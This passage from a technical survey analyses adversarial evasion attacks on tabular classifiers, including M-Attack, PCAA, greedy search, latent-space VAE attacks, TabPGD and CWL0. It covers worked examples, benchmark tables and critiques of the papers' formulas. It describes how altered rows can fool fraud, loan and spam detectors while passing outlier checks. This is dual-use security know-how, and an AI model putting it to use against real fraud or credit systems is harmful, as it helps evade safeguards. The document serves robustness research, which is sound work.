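Xu and colleagues illustrate the third limit with an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status changes from child to parent. Each value is permitted on its own, but a detector or a loan officer would probably notice the combination. M-Attack discourages such rows with a mixed Mahalanobis distance, which adds categorical features to the distance He and colleagues used in their benchmark.

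The extension treats each one-hot coordinate as a column of zeros and ones and computes one covariance matrix for the whole table. The entry for age and "parent" depends on how much the average age of parents differs from that of everyone else. The entry for two categories depends on how often they occur together. M-Attack then subtracts λ times the distance between the original and altered rows from its objective. (The printed formulas for these two kinds of entry have the wrong sign, but computing the matrix from its definition gives the right one.)

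The coordinates of a one-hot block always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. M-Attack keeps only the m directions in which the data vary most and inverts the matrix along those. Movement in any other direction does not add to the distance. If one column in a loan table always equals the sum of two others, the data never vary in the direction that breaks the sum. M-Attack drops that direction, so the part of a change that breaks the sum adds nothing to the distance. The distance can discourage unusual combinations, but it cannot enforce relation constraints.

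### M-Attack against sequential attacks

Xu and colleagues tested M-Attack on three datasets.

- **IEEE-CIS** contains online payments, some of them fraudulent, with 108 numerical and 32 categorical features.
- **Home Credit** contains loan applications, with 73 numerical and 28 categorical features.
- **Criteo** records whether people clicked on advertisements, with 13 numerical and 7 categorical features.

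They dropped every categorical feature with more than 50 categories. The target was a two-layer MLP with 64 hidden nodes.

An attack counted as successful only if the model classified the original row correctly but misclassified the altered version, and a detector did not flag the altered version. The detector estimates how densely clean rows cluster around a given point and flags any point whose density is below the 10th percentile for clean rows, so it also flags about one genuine row in ten. This measure is stricter than a plain success rate, but it is not a feasible success rate, because the detector checks how common a row is and does not check whether it breaks any rules.

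The two rival attacks first run ℓ1-PGD on the numerical features, then choose categories. Both change one categorical feature at a time, measure the effect on the model, and select the ε₂ features with the largest effect. One attack then tries every combination of categories for those features, while the other picks the best category for each feature in turn. Choosing the categories first gave similar results.

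M-Attack had a higher success rate than the other two attacks on IEEE-CIS and Criteo. All three did well on Home Credit, so that dataset shows little difference between them. ℓ1-PGD with one-by-one selection was the fastest, although M-Attack's running time did not grow with ε₂. The results appear only as graphs, so the size of M-Attack's lead is hard to state precisely.

A second comparison gives better evidence for updating numbers and categories together. Xu and colleagues added the distance penalty to all three attacks and, for 100 random test rows, plotted the loss each reached against the distance. At similar distances, M-Attack reached the highest loss, and its lead was largest when the distance was small. We would expect this if the best numerical change depends on which category the row ends up with. The paper describes adding the penalty to the other two attacks only for this comparison,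 so some of M-Attack's lead in the success rates may come from the penalty rather than the joint search.

### Greedy search and its cost

An alternative to using probabilities is to try categories directly and compare the results. Yang and colleagues' Greedy Attack blanks out each feature in turn to find the k most influential ones. It then goes through those features in order, trying every allowed value and keeping the best. Changing five characters this way reduced a character-based news classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing.

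A text attack can blank out a word by replacing it with empty padding, but a marital-status column has no neutral value. The greedy attack compared with PCAA therefore tries every category of every feature when ranking features. With n features, d categories per feature and a budget of ε changes, it needs about nd + εd model evaluations. Trying every combination of categories for the chosen features needs about nd + d^ε.

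One of PCAA's datasets, IPS, is a collection of network attack reports, each with 20 log entries with 1,103 possible values. At a budget of two, greedy search needs about 24,000 evaluations per row and the full search about 1.2 million. At a budget of three, the full search needs about 1.3 billion.

Ordinary tables are much smaller. The benchmark's version of Adult has eight categorical columns with 99 categories in total, so there are only 91 ways to switch one category and at most about 3,600 ways to switch two. An attacker could try them all. Using probabilities therefore saves little computation when a table has few categories and the budget is one or two changes. It saves more when columns hold hundreds of values, or when numerical features have to change at the same time.

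Another weakness of greedy search is that it ranks features by their separate effects, so it may miss a pair of changes that fools the model only in combination. Stepwise versions address this by testing each new candidate together with every subset of the earlier changes, but the number of subsets doubles at each step.

Bao, Han and colleagues propose a faster search called FEAT in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs*. It uses gradients to shortlist influential features, then favors those that have worked well so far while occasionally trying the others. On IPS with a budget of five, stepwise search took 136 seconds per row and succeeded 80% of the time, while FEAT took 0.28 seconds and succeeded 92% of the time. Bao and colleagues also report only 111 model queries per row for FEAT, which is hard to reconcile with their own complexity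 formula, under which FEAT must try all 1,103 values of at least one feature. Even if the query count is wrong, the running times suggest that search can be fast.

### PCAA's results

PCAA uses the same probabilities and the same penalty as M-Attack, without the numerical features or the Mahalanobis distance. On each pass it averages the gradient over several Gumbel-softmax draws, updates the probabilities, and clips them. (The pseudocode clips with a maximum where it needs a minimum, which would push every entry up to the limit.)

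The PCAA paper, from the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports results on three datasets: IPS; the AG collection of news articles, where each character is a feature; and Splice, a set of gene fragments with 60 positions and five possible values at each. None is a typical tabular dataset or has numerical columns. The table gives success rates, with average running times in seconds in brackets. "Full search" tries every combination for the most influential features, and "guided greedy" uses gradients to rank the features.

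| Dataset and budget | Full search | Greedy | Guided greedy | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, 2 changes | 81.2% (2,028) | 71.3% (38.1) | 63.7% (2.0) | 80.5% (13.8) |
| IPS, 5 changes | over 10 hours | 91.2% (43.2) | 82.4% (4.6) | 96.6% (14.6) |
| AG news, 1 change | 41.2% (15.3) | 41.2% (15.3) | 32.4% (0.4) | 46.3% (16.0) |
| AG news, 4 changes | 83.1% (19,160) | 74.5% (15.7) | 67.5% (0.6) | 84.7% (17.8) |
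| Splice, 5 changes | 92.6% (8.3) | 83.7% (0.9) | 80.5% (0.04) | 92.9% (3.0) |

PCAA roughly matches the full search, and its running time barely changes with the budget. It is not especially fast, because every pass needs several gradient computations. On Splice, where each position has only five values, plain greedy search was about three times as fast as PCAA. Across all datasets and budgets, PCAA led plain greedy search by at most 10.4 percentage points, and the lead disappeared on Splice with one change. PCAA led guided greedy search by 10 to 26 points.

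The AG result for one change is suspicious because PCAA's success rate is five points higher than the full search's. The full search tries every possible change, so no attack can reach a higher loss. The way the paper counts successes may explain the gap. The search attacks submit only the row with the highest loss, while PCAA tries several values of ζ, draws 100 rows for each, and succeeds if any row within the budget fools the model. With four news categories, the model may classify the row with the highest loss correctly but misclassify another. If so, part of PCAA's advantage comes from having more attempts, and the comparison would be fairer if the search attacks could submit every row they tried.

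The distorted penalty seems to do less harm in practice than one would expect from the arithmetic. Xu and colleagues plotted the final probabilities for three random IPS features at each of three budgets. In every case one category, sometimes the original and sometimes a new one, was far more likely than the rest, so PCAA does settle on definite switches. Running the attack with several values of ζ and checking the number of changes in each draw should also help.

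Because PCAA can attack many rows at once, developers can also use it to train more robust models. On AG news, training on PCAA's examples cut the error rate under PCAA from 80.8% to 49.5%, but raised the error rate on unaltered articles from 8.7% to 14.6%. The training also helped against the full search, under which the error rate fell from 83.1% to 50.7%.

### Moving through a latent space

A neural network can also learn a single continuous space that represents both numbers and categories. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses each row into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder that turns latent vectors back into rows. For each categorical feature, the decoder outputs a probability for every category and picks the most likely one. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He and colleagues change a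 row's latent vector, then decode it to get the altered row.

Their attack applies C&W to δ, the change to the latent vector, for up to 300 steps. Each step decodes the current vector into a row, passes the row to the target model, and sends the gradient back through the target model and the decoder. Because the decoder was trained on real rows, a small δ should give a plausible row.

He and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, using PGD on the original features as a baseline. The table gives their results for an MLP. "Outliers" means the share of altered rows that a statistical test flags as unusual.

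| Dataset | PGD: success rate | PGD: outliers | Latent attack: success rate | Latent attack: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Electricity | 62.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Pendigits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Covertype | 95.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

On phishing and Covertype, the latent attack fooled the model about as often as PGD and produced far fewer outliers. On Adult, its success rate was just over half of PGD's, but its rows were more typical. He et al. also score each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of rows that are not outliers. On Adult, the latent attack scores 42.6% and PGD scores 20.8%.

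The score differs from the share of rows that are both misclassified and typical unless the two outcomes are independent. If an attack fools the model on half the rows and produces outliers on half, the score is 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 50%. M-Attack's test avoids this problem by checking both conditions on each row.

The outlier test also favours the latent attack, because it measures distance in the latent space of the same VAE, and the attack keeps its moves in that space short. A detector that did not depend on the VAE would better show how noticeable these rows are. As printed, the test compares an ordinary distance with a threshold meant for squared distances. For Adult, whose latent vectors have 16 coordinates, this would make the threshold 26.3 instead of 5.1.

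Working in latent space does not by itself keep rows typical. When He and colleagues ran PGD on the latent vectors, 79.4% of the altered Adult rows were outliers, slightly more than with PGD on the original features. The penalty on the length of δ seems to matter more than the choice of space. DeltaZ, another latent attack, rescales the latent vector. Its outlier rate on Adult was 50.0%, lower than that of He and colleagues' own method.

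The attack also depends heavily on how well the VAE reproduces a row. German credit has only 1,000 rows, and the VAE restored 73.9% of its categories correctly. Each row has eleven categorical features, so on average nearly three would be wrong before the attack changed anything. On Adult, the VAE restored 98.6% correctly, or about one wrong category in every nine rows.

The number of changed features is harder to control than in M-Attack because one latent coordinate can affect many columns. On Adult, the attack changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 features. He et al. tried to reduce that number with a smooth approximation of ℓ0, but the average stayed between 4.65 and 4.88. An ℓ1 penalty at its strongest setting cut the success rate from 51% to 29%, and the attack still changed an average of 4.55 features.

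Part of the reason may be that a decoder rarely reproduces a number exactly. This version of Adult has four numerical features, so an average of 4.66 changed features would fit all four shifting slightly in each row, plus an average of less than one category change. But if those small shifts were accidental, they should have been easy to undo. He and colleagues tried removing changes one at a time while keeping the attack successful. Across all datasets and models, this reduced the number of changed features in only one case, the MLP on phishing data. They conclude that most of the changes were necessary for the attack to work.

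## Discrete steps inside the gradient loop: TabPGD

TabPGD picks a definite category on every pass, so it always tests the model on a row with valid values. M-Attack and PCAA instead keep categories fractional during the search and draw definite ones at the end. Ben-Tov and colleagues designed TabPGD as the main part of CaFA, a system for testing how easily neural networks for tabular data fail. CaFA also learns rules that link columns and uses a solver to repair rows that break them. TabPGD runs before that repair and enforces only structure constraints.

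### Distance as a fraction of each column's range

TabPGD divides the change in each ordered feature by that feature's range. Ordered features are the continuous and whole-number ones. If Rᵢ is the range of feature i and δᵢ is its change, the standardised ℓ∞ distance is

standardised ℓ∞(δ) = maxᵢ |δᵢ / Rᵢ|

where i runs over the ordered features only. A budget of ε lets feature i move anywhere from xᵢ − εRᵢ to xᵢ + εRᵢ. In their experiments, Ben-Tov and colleagues set ε to 1/30, so no ordered feature may move by more than about 3.3% of its range. Each step covers a hundredth of that distance. The table shows what these settings mean for four columns of the Adult data.

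| Column | Range | One step | Limit at ε = 1/30 | Largest whole-number change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 73 years | 0.024 | 2.43 | 2 years |
| Weekly hours | 98 hours | 0.033 | 3.27 | 3 hours |
| Education level | 15 levels | 0.005 | 0.5 | none |
| Capital gains | 99,999 dollars | 33.3 | 3,333 | 3,333 dollars |

For the ordered columns, this is the same as an ordinary ℓ∞ budget after min–max scaling, which He and colleagues used in their benchmark. But 1/30 is much smaller than the budget of 0.3 in the earlier example, which let an age move by about 22 years.

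Education level in the Adult data is a whole number from 1 to 16, so a limit of half a level means it can't change. The same is true of any whole-number feature with a range below 30. The limit has little to do with effort, since claiming one more level of education on a form may be easier than changing one's age by two years.

The range also depends only on the two most extreme values in a column. If a typing error gave one person an age of 163, the range would double to 146 years and every other person's age could move by four years. Correct data can cause a similar problem. Most people in the Adult data report no capital gains, but because the column runs to 99,999 dollars, TabPGD may give any of them a gain of up to 3,333 dollars.

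### The algorithm

TabPGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random valid row inside the standardised ℓ∞ budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current row.
3. Move each ordered feature by α · Rᵢ in the direction that raises the loss, where α is the step size as a fraction of the range.
4. Add the gradient for each category coordinate to a running total.
5. Keep the new values of continuous features, round those of whole-number features, and set each categorical feature to the category with the largest running total.
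6. Clip every feature to its permitted range, then clip the ordered features to the budget.
7. Stop if the model misclassifies the row. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up after 100 passes.

TabPGD needs one gradient per pass, like plain PGD, and Ben-Tov and colleagues measured similar running times for the two attacks. For ordered features, it uses only the sign of the gradient, as plain PGD does. For categorical features, it also uses the gradient's size, because it has to compare one category with another.

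The 39-year-old in the earlier example works 40 hours a week in the private sector. Assume also an education level of 13, no random start, and a gradient that is positive for age, hours, education level and self-employed, and negative for private and government. The first scaled step moves the ordered features to 39.024 years, 40.033 hours and level 13.005. Assume for now that rounding moves each up to the next whole number, giving 40, 41 and 14. Self-employed has the largest gradient, so the work class becomes (0, 1, 0). Clipping then returns the education level to 13, because level 14 is outside the budget.

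The result is a 40-year-old who works 41 hours a week, is self-employed and has the same education as before. Every value is valid. Plain PGD with a step of 0.1 turned the same work class into 0.9 private and 0.1 self-employed.

### Rounding small steps

The example depends on how TabPGD rounds, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to the text, whole-number features are rounded to the nearest integer, but the pseudocode uses the symbol for rounding up. Neither rule works well if taken literally.

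Rounding to the closest integer would undo most steps. One step moves an age by 0.024 years, so 39 becomes 39.024 and rounds back to 39. Every pass repeats this, so the age is still 39 after 100 passes. To change the rounded value, a step must cover at least half a unit, which requires a feature with a range of at least 1,500. Capital gains would change, but age, hours and education level would not.

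Rounding up lets age and hours rise but not fall, except through the random start. An upward step moves an age of 39 to 39.024, which rounds up to 40, while a downward step moves it to 38.976, which rounds up to 39 again.

A workable rule is to round each step away from the current value, so that any step up or down changes the value by at least one. The code presumably does something like this. In one of the paper's altered web pages, the address is one character longer but has one fewer digit. Whole numbers can therefore fall as well as rise, although the random start or the later repair, rather than a gradient step, could have lowered the digit count.

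With this rule, the step size of ε/100 has almost no effect on columns with short ranges. Age reaches its limit of two years on the second pass, and weekly hours reach their limit of three on the third. The remaining passes can still change categories and columns with wide ranges, such as capital gains, or move age and hours back if the gradient changes sign.

Clipping after rounding can also produce fractional values. Literal clipping would reduce an education level of 14 to its upper limit of 13.5 and an age of 42 to 41.43. Since TabPGD can stop immediately after clipping, it could return such a row. The attack only respects its own structure constraints if it clips to the nearest whole number inside the budget, here level 13 and age 41.

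Continuous features need no rounding, but the step size limits how far they can move. A hundred steps of ε/100 add up to ε, so a feature that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. If the random start puts it at the lower edge, a hundred upward steps only return it to its original value.

The measured distances suggest that the experiments used a much narrower random start, or none. A uniform random offset would move each of the phishing data's two continuous features by ε/2 on average, or 0.017. If a feature began at the end of its range, clipping would remove the offsets in one direction and halve the average to 0.008. The largest change to any ordered feature should therefore average at least 0.008, but it averaged 0.007 in the feasible rows that fooled the model. This average covers only about a fifth of the rows, and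 rows that move less are probably more likely to be feasible, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

On the Adult data, the same average was 0.011. One hour of work is 0.010 of that feature's range and one year of age is 0.014 of its range, so the average would fit an attack that changes whole-number features by about one unit and stops early.

### Adding up gradients for categories

Suppose a row's current category is a and the attack considers switching to b. The coordinate for a falls from 1 to 0 and the coordinate for b rises from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by roughly g_b − g_a. Since g_a is the same for every b, the best switch is to the category with the largest gradient. If the current category already has the largest gradient, the row should keep it.

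This estimate can be poor because a gradient describes small changes, while a switch moves two coordinates across their full range. A category that looks promising from the old row may look bad after the switch. If the attack used only the latest gradient, it could switch back and then repeat the same two switches indefinitely.

TabPGD avoids some of this by summing the gradients from all passes so far. The table shows one work-class feature over three passes, with made-up gradients. Each group of three numbers is for private, self-employed and government, in that order.

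| Pass | Current category | Gradient | Running total | Next category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private | (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | Self-employed |
| 2 | Self-employed | (0.2, −0.1, 0.0) | (0.0, 0.2, 0.1) | Self-employed |
| 3 | Self-employed | (0.1, −0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | Government |

On the second pass, the latest gradient alone would switch the row back to private, but the running total keeps it at self-employed. On the third pass, the total over all three gradients is enough to switch the row to government.

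The running total also lets small gradients accumulate over many passes until their sum is large enough to switch the category. If TabPGD instead moved the category coordinates by small steps and rounded each block to a valid category after each step, rounding would restore the old category every time, just as it restores an age of 39.

TabPGD's main weakness is that it gives the gradient from the first pass as much weight as the latest one, even if every other feature has changed since. After 50 passes, a few new gradients may be too small to change the chosen category, so the attack can get stuck with one that no longer helps. TabPGD also doesn't check whether a switch raised the loss. The greedy attacks compared with PCAA do, but they need many more model evaluations.

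### Categories outside the budget

TabPGD avoids the conflict within a single ℓ∞ budget by applying the budget only to ordered features. Changes to numerical features can stay within 3.3% of their range while categories switch completely.

But this means the budget places no limit on changes to categories. An attack on an Adult row could change all seven categorical features, including race, sex and native country, so that the row described a different person, and the standardised ℓ∞ distance would still be 0. Adding one hour to the working week would produce a larger distance. M-Attack, by contrast, has a separate budget for the number of categorical features that may change.

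The selection rule doesn't favour the original category. Taken literally, it gives every categorical feature the category with the largest gradient on the first pass, even if the switch would barely affect the prediction. In a column with 40 countries, 39 of the options change the value. Plain PGD similarly moves every numerical feature by the full step, however little that feature affects the prediction.

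The Adult rows that were feasible and fooled the model had an average of 4.44 of their 13 features changed. This average seems low for a rule that reconsiders seven categories at once, probably because the rows that met both conditions, about a sixth of the total, were the ones TabPGD changed least. Ben-Tov and colleagues have an extension that reduces the number of changed features by freezing less important ones one at a time.

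The attacks in He and colleagues' benchmark mostly changed numbers and left categories alone. TabPGD may well do the reverse. In feasible successes on all three CaFA datasets, the largest change to an ordered feature averaged between a fifth and just over a third of the budget, so category switches may account for much of the attack's success. Running TabPGD with ε = 0, which fixes all the numbers, would show how much category switches can achieve alone. I think this would be more informative than trying another nonzero ε, because it would isolate the category switches, which have no budget.

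### Learned embeddings

TabNet, the other type of network in the CaFA experiments, looks up a learned embedding for each category instead of reading a one-hot block. Ben-Tov and colleagues adapted TabPGD to it using an idea from an earlier attack on malware detectors. On each pass, the attack moves the embedding as if its coordinates were continuous features, then picks the category whose embedding is closest to the new point.

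Suppose the embeddings are (0.2, −1.1) for private, (0.9, −0.4) for self-employed and (−0.8, 0.5) for government. If both gradients are positive, a step of 0.1 from private leads to (0.3, −1.0). This point is 0.14 from private and 0.85 from self-employed, so the row stays private. A step of 0.4 leads to (0.6, −0.7), which is 0.57 from private and 0.42 from self-employed, so the category changes to self-employed.

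Small steps therefore fail here for the same reason they fail with rounded whole numbers. Each pass starts again from the embedding of the chosen category, so partial progress is lost. To avoid this, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a line search, which tries several step sizes and keeps the one that gives the most successful attack. This serves a similar purpose to the running total in the one-hot version, but it looks for a large enough jump in a single pass instead of collecting evidence over many.

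This version takes its gradient at the embedding, after the look-up, so it also avoids the blocked gradients that probably stopped FGSM and BIM from changing categories in the benchmark. Every row that reaches the network still has a valid category.

The paper's detailed TabNet results all include the feature-freezing extension. Before any repair of relation constraints, TabPGD with feature freezing fooled TabNet on 83.7% of phishing rows, 52.5% of bank rows and 82.0% of Adult rows. It fooled multilayer perceptrons on 94.0%, 78.1% and 87.5%, respectively.

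TabNet may be more robust than a plain network, especially on the bank data, but the attacks on the two types of network are not the same. The category with the closest embedding may not be the one that raises the loss most. A useful category may lie far away in the embedding space, or in a different direction from the gradient at the current point. The results therefore don't show whether TabNet is more robust or the attack on it searches less effectively.

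### How often TabPGD fools the models

The three CaFA datasets differ in size and in how hard they are to classify. Half of the web pages in the phishing data are fraudulent. The bank data records whether customers bought a service after a marketing call. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 87% of each dataset for training and 13% for testing. Their multilayer perceptrons have five hidden layers with 128 nodes each.

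| Dataset | Rows | Features used | Categorical features | Accuracy: multilayer perceptron | Accuracy: TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 10,000 | 10 of 48 | 5 | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Bank | 45,000 | 11 of 16 | 4 | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Adult | 32,500 | 13 | 7 | 86.1% | 87.0% |

The bank accuracy is less impressive than it looks because only 5,200 of the 45,000 customers bought the service. A model that always predicted "no" would be right about 88.4% of the time, compared with about 75% on Adult and 50% on phishing.

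TabPGD fooled the multilayer perceptrons on 99.8% of phishing rows, 77.1% of bank rows and 86.6% of Adult rows. Each figure is the average of three runs of 1,000 test rows each. At this stage the attack had not enforced any relation constraints.

CaFA's success rate includes rows that the model misclassified before the attack. If those rows stayed wrong, TabPGD flipped about 99.8% of the correctly classified rows in the phishing dataset, 74% in bank and 84% in Adult. The correction is small for phishing, where the model made few mistakes before the attack.

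The lower rate on the bank data has at least two possible explanations. Most correctly classified customers there did not buy the service, so the attack usually has to turn a "no" into a "yes", and the model rarely predicts "yes". The bank data also has the smallest share of categorical features, so TabPGD can make fewer changes that its budget doesn't restrict. Three datasets are too few to tell which matters more.

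### The comparison with plain PGD

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran plain PGD on the same models with a budget of 100, a step size of 1 and up to 100 passes, also stopping at the first misclassification. The attack fooled every model on every row. In the table, "feasible" means a row fooled the model and satisfied the relation rules that CaFA mined from the training data. Neither attack had access to those rules or used the solver.

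| Dataset | Plain PGD: fooled | Plain PGD: feasible | TabPGD: fooled | TabPGD: feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100% | 0.3% | 99.8% | 19.3% |
| Bank | 100% | 4.9% | 77.1% | 9.9% |
| Adult | 100% | 3.5% | 86.6% | 16.3% |

Plain PGD's 100% success rate doesn't make it the stronger attack. A step of 1 can switch on several categories in the same one-hot block, and it can move a feature that measures a share of links across its entire range. The resulting row is unlike anything in the model's training data, so misclassifying it is weak evidence of what a real attacker could do.

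The settings also make it hard to compare the two attacks' effort. If plain PGD worked in the columns' natural units, its budget of 100 exceeds the whole 73-year range of age, which TabPGD may change by only two years. The same budget limits changes in capital gains to 100 dollars, while TabPGD may change them by up to 3,333. Plain PGD is therefore much less restricted than TabPGD on narrow columns like age but about 33 times more restricted on capital gains, and no single budget in natural units could match TabPGD's limits on both.

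Ben-Tov and colleagues say they chose each attack's settings to maximise its feasible success rate, so they did not deliberately handicap plain PGD. But its few feasible successes are hard to interpret, because plain PGD leaves invalid one-hot blocks in nearly every row it changes. If any of those rows counted as feasible, the feasibility test probably either does not check the encoding or first converts each block back to a valid category. If it converts a row after recording the model's prediction, the converted row may no longer fool the model.

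A second set of experiments used more permissive mined rules, which gave plain PGD a better chance. With tuned settings and again without access to the rules, PGD had a feasible success rate of 3.3% on phishing, 54.3% on bank and 24.5% on Adult. TabPGD did better on all three datasets, with 54.7%, 66.9% and 79.0%, though its lead on bank was modest. The feasible success rate also depends heavily on the rules. TabPGD chose changes the same way in both sets of experiments, but its rate on Adult rose from 16.3% in the first to 79.0% in the second.

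These comparisons change several things at once, including the scaled steps, the valid categories and the size of the budget. One experiment on the phishing data comes closer to separating their effects. Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt Sheatsley and colleagues' earlier PGD variant, which enforces structure constraints. Under the permissive rules, its feasible success rate was 2.8%, slightly below plain PGD's 3.3%. This suggests that valid categories alone are not enough, and Ben-Tov and colleagues credit much of their own attack's success to how it handles features with different scales. However, Sheatsley and colleagues had reported that 25% of their altered rows satisfied the rules, compared with 2.8% for the rebuilt version, so the rebuilt version may not fairly represent the original.

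A more informative baseline would run plain PGD on min–max scaled columns, with a budget of 1/30 for ordered features and no limit on category coordinates, and convert the categories once at the end. It would be allowed the same changes as TabPGD and differ mainly in when it chooses discrete categories. The results support TabPGD over unmodified PGD, but without this comparison they don't show how much TabPGD gains by making discrete choices inside the loop.

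## Reducing the number of changed features: the CWL0 extension

TabPGD keeps each numerical change small but still changes many features. Among the rows that fooled the multilayer perceptron and satisfied the mined rules, it changed on average more than half of the features in the phishing and bank datasets, and about a third in Adult. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduce the number of changed features with an extension called CWL0, which runs TabPGD repeatedly and bars one more feature from changing after each run.

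### Why a count is hard to minimise

Spam filter researchers were early to measure an attacker's effort by the number of changed features. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) describes each email by 200 yes-or-no features, which record whether particular words appear. The spammer's effort is the number of words added or removed. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same count to measure a filter's "hardness of evasion", which is the smallest number of words a spammer has to change, averaged over the spam emails.

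Adding or removing a word changes its feature by exactly 1, so the number of changes equals their total size. With other features, the two can differ widely. Demontis and colleagues also attacked a detector that counts keywords in PDF files, where the best strategy is to insert one keyword as many times as possible, so they had to cap each keyword at its highest count in the training data. An attack that minimises only ℓ0 does not limit the size of its changes, which is why Ben-Tov and colleagues limit the size first and then reduce the number of changes.

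Finding the smallest number of changes is easy for a linear classifier. The attacker sorts the features by how far each can move the score and works down the list until the prediction changes. In a neural network, the effect of one change depends on the others, so no fixed order works for every row. An attacker could try all 8,191 combinations of 13 features, but the 140 features of the IEEE-CIS payments data have about 10⁴² combinations. *RLGPA* (2026), which presents a sparse attack on images, notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large input.

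Gradients don't help directly either. A feature adds 1 to the count as soon as it changes, and changing it further adds nothing. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the feature's original value, where it is undefined.

### Fewer changes or smaller ones

Suppose a linear fraud detector flags a row, and the row's score must fall by 4 to pass. Four features can lower the score by at most 2.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 within their size limits. The attacker can push the first two to their limits, which lowers the score by 4.5, or move all four two-thirds of the way, which lowers it by exactly 4. The table assumes that the attacker uses the strongest features first and moves each by the same share of its limit.

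| Features changed | Greatest possible fall | Share of its limit each must use | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | not enough | – |
| 2 | 4.5 | 89% | 1.78 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 73% | 2.18 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 67% | 2.67 |

An attacker who wants to keep the largest single change as small as possible changes all four features. An attacker who wants to change the fewest features changes two. Minimizing the total change also means changing only two, which is why M-Attack's ℓ1 steps tend to leave most columns unchanged.

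The size limit also determines how many features the attacker must change. If no feature could use more than 70% of its limit, changing three features would lower the score by only 3.85, and the attacker would need all four. If the limits doubled, changing the first feature alone could be enough. A count of changed features is therefore hard to interpret without the size limit. CaFA limits changes in ordered features to 1/30 of the range and sets no size limit for categorical features.

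The two measures can also rank the safety of models differently. For example, a second detector could have four features that can each lower the score by 1.5. The total is still 6, so an attacker who moves all the features equally still has to move each by two-thirds of its limit. But any two features now lower the score by only 3, so the attacker has to change at least three features. Demontis and colleagues found this effect in practice. The linear classifier whose training favoured even weights lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changed words or keywords grew.

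An ℓ∞ test can't detect this difference. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA with an ℓ∞ budget to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a row by its similarity to training rows. It concludes from image and tabular experiments that kernel machines are more robust. Comparing the models by the number of changed features could rank them differently.

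### How CWL0 chooses what to freeze

CWL0 uses the method of another attack by Carlini and Wagner, which reduces the number of changed pixels in an image.

1. Run TabPGD to get an altered row.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that row.
3. Give each feature the score pᵢ = gᵢ · δᵢ / Rᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient, δᵢ its change and Rᵢ its range. For a categorical feature, add up the scores of its one-hot coordinates.
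4. Freeze the feature with the lowest score, so that it keeps its original value in all later runs.
5. Run TabPGD again on the features that remain. Stop when the attack makes no further progress, or after 30 runs.

The limit of 30 runs should never matter on these datasets, because a row with 13 features has none left to freeze after 13 runs. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured similar running times for TabPGD with and without CWL0. Each run stops at the first misclassification, so most runs probably need far fewer than 100 passes.

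Rerunning the whole attack after each freeze takes a lot of computation, but undoing changes without rerunning it can fail. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example has moved all four features two-thirds of the way to their limits. Undoing the weakest change raises the score by 0.33, and the detector flags the row again. Undoing any of the other three also gets the row flagged, so every change looks necessary. But a new run without the weakest feature can succeed by moving the other three from 67% to 73% of their limits.

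This may explain why He and colleagues reduced the number of changed features in only one case when they tried to undo their latent-space attack's changes one at a time. If they kept the other changes fixed, they could not have found a smaller set of features that works only when those features are changed more.

One weakness of CWL0 is that it never unfreezes a feature. Read literally, the rule can even freeze features that TabPGD left unchanged, because their score of 0 is lower than the score of any change that helps the attack. Freezing such a feature doesn't reduce the number of changed features, and it prevents the attack from later changing that feature in place of two weaker changes.

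### The units of the score

The product gᵢ · δᵢ estimates how much a change adds to the loss. For a category switch, summing this product over the coordinates gives the new category's gradient minus the old one's, which is the same difference TabPGD uses to choose a category. If the gradients are 0.4 for self-employed and −0.3 for private, a switch from private to self-employed scores 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

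Dividing by the range makes the score depend on the feature's units. If age is in years, its gradient is the rise in loss per year, and multiplying it by the change in years gives a rise in loss. This product is the same in months, because the gradient is a twelfth as large and the change is twelve times as large. But the range is 876 in months instead of 73 in years, so dividing by it makes the score a twelfth as large. The table shows five changes to an Adult row, with made-up gradients and all columns in their natural units.

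| Feature | Change | Estimated effect on the loss | Score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work class | private to self-employed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weekly hours | +3 hours | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Capital gains | +3,000 dollars | 0.06 | 0.0000006 |
| Age | +2 years | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Marital status | married to divorced | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Marital status contributes least, so it should be frozen first. The printed score would instead freeze capital gains, age and hours, in that order, before marital status. When features are in natural units, the score removes useful numerical changes before useless category switches because a one-hot coordinate has a range of 1.

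The ranking depends on the units of the gradient, which the paper doesn't specify. The multilayer perceptrons take normalised inputs, so the calculation may use standard deviations throughout. In that case, it makes no difference whether age is recorded in years or months, but CWL0 still divides each numerical contribution by the number of standard deviations in the column's range. That number is about 5.4 for age, and larger for a column with a few extreme values. If the gradient is instead computed for min–max scaled columns and the change is measured in natural units, the ranges cancel and the score equals the estimated effect.

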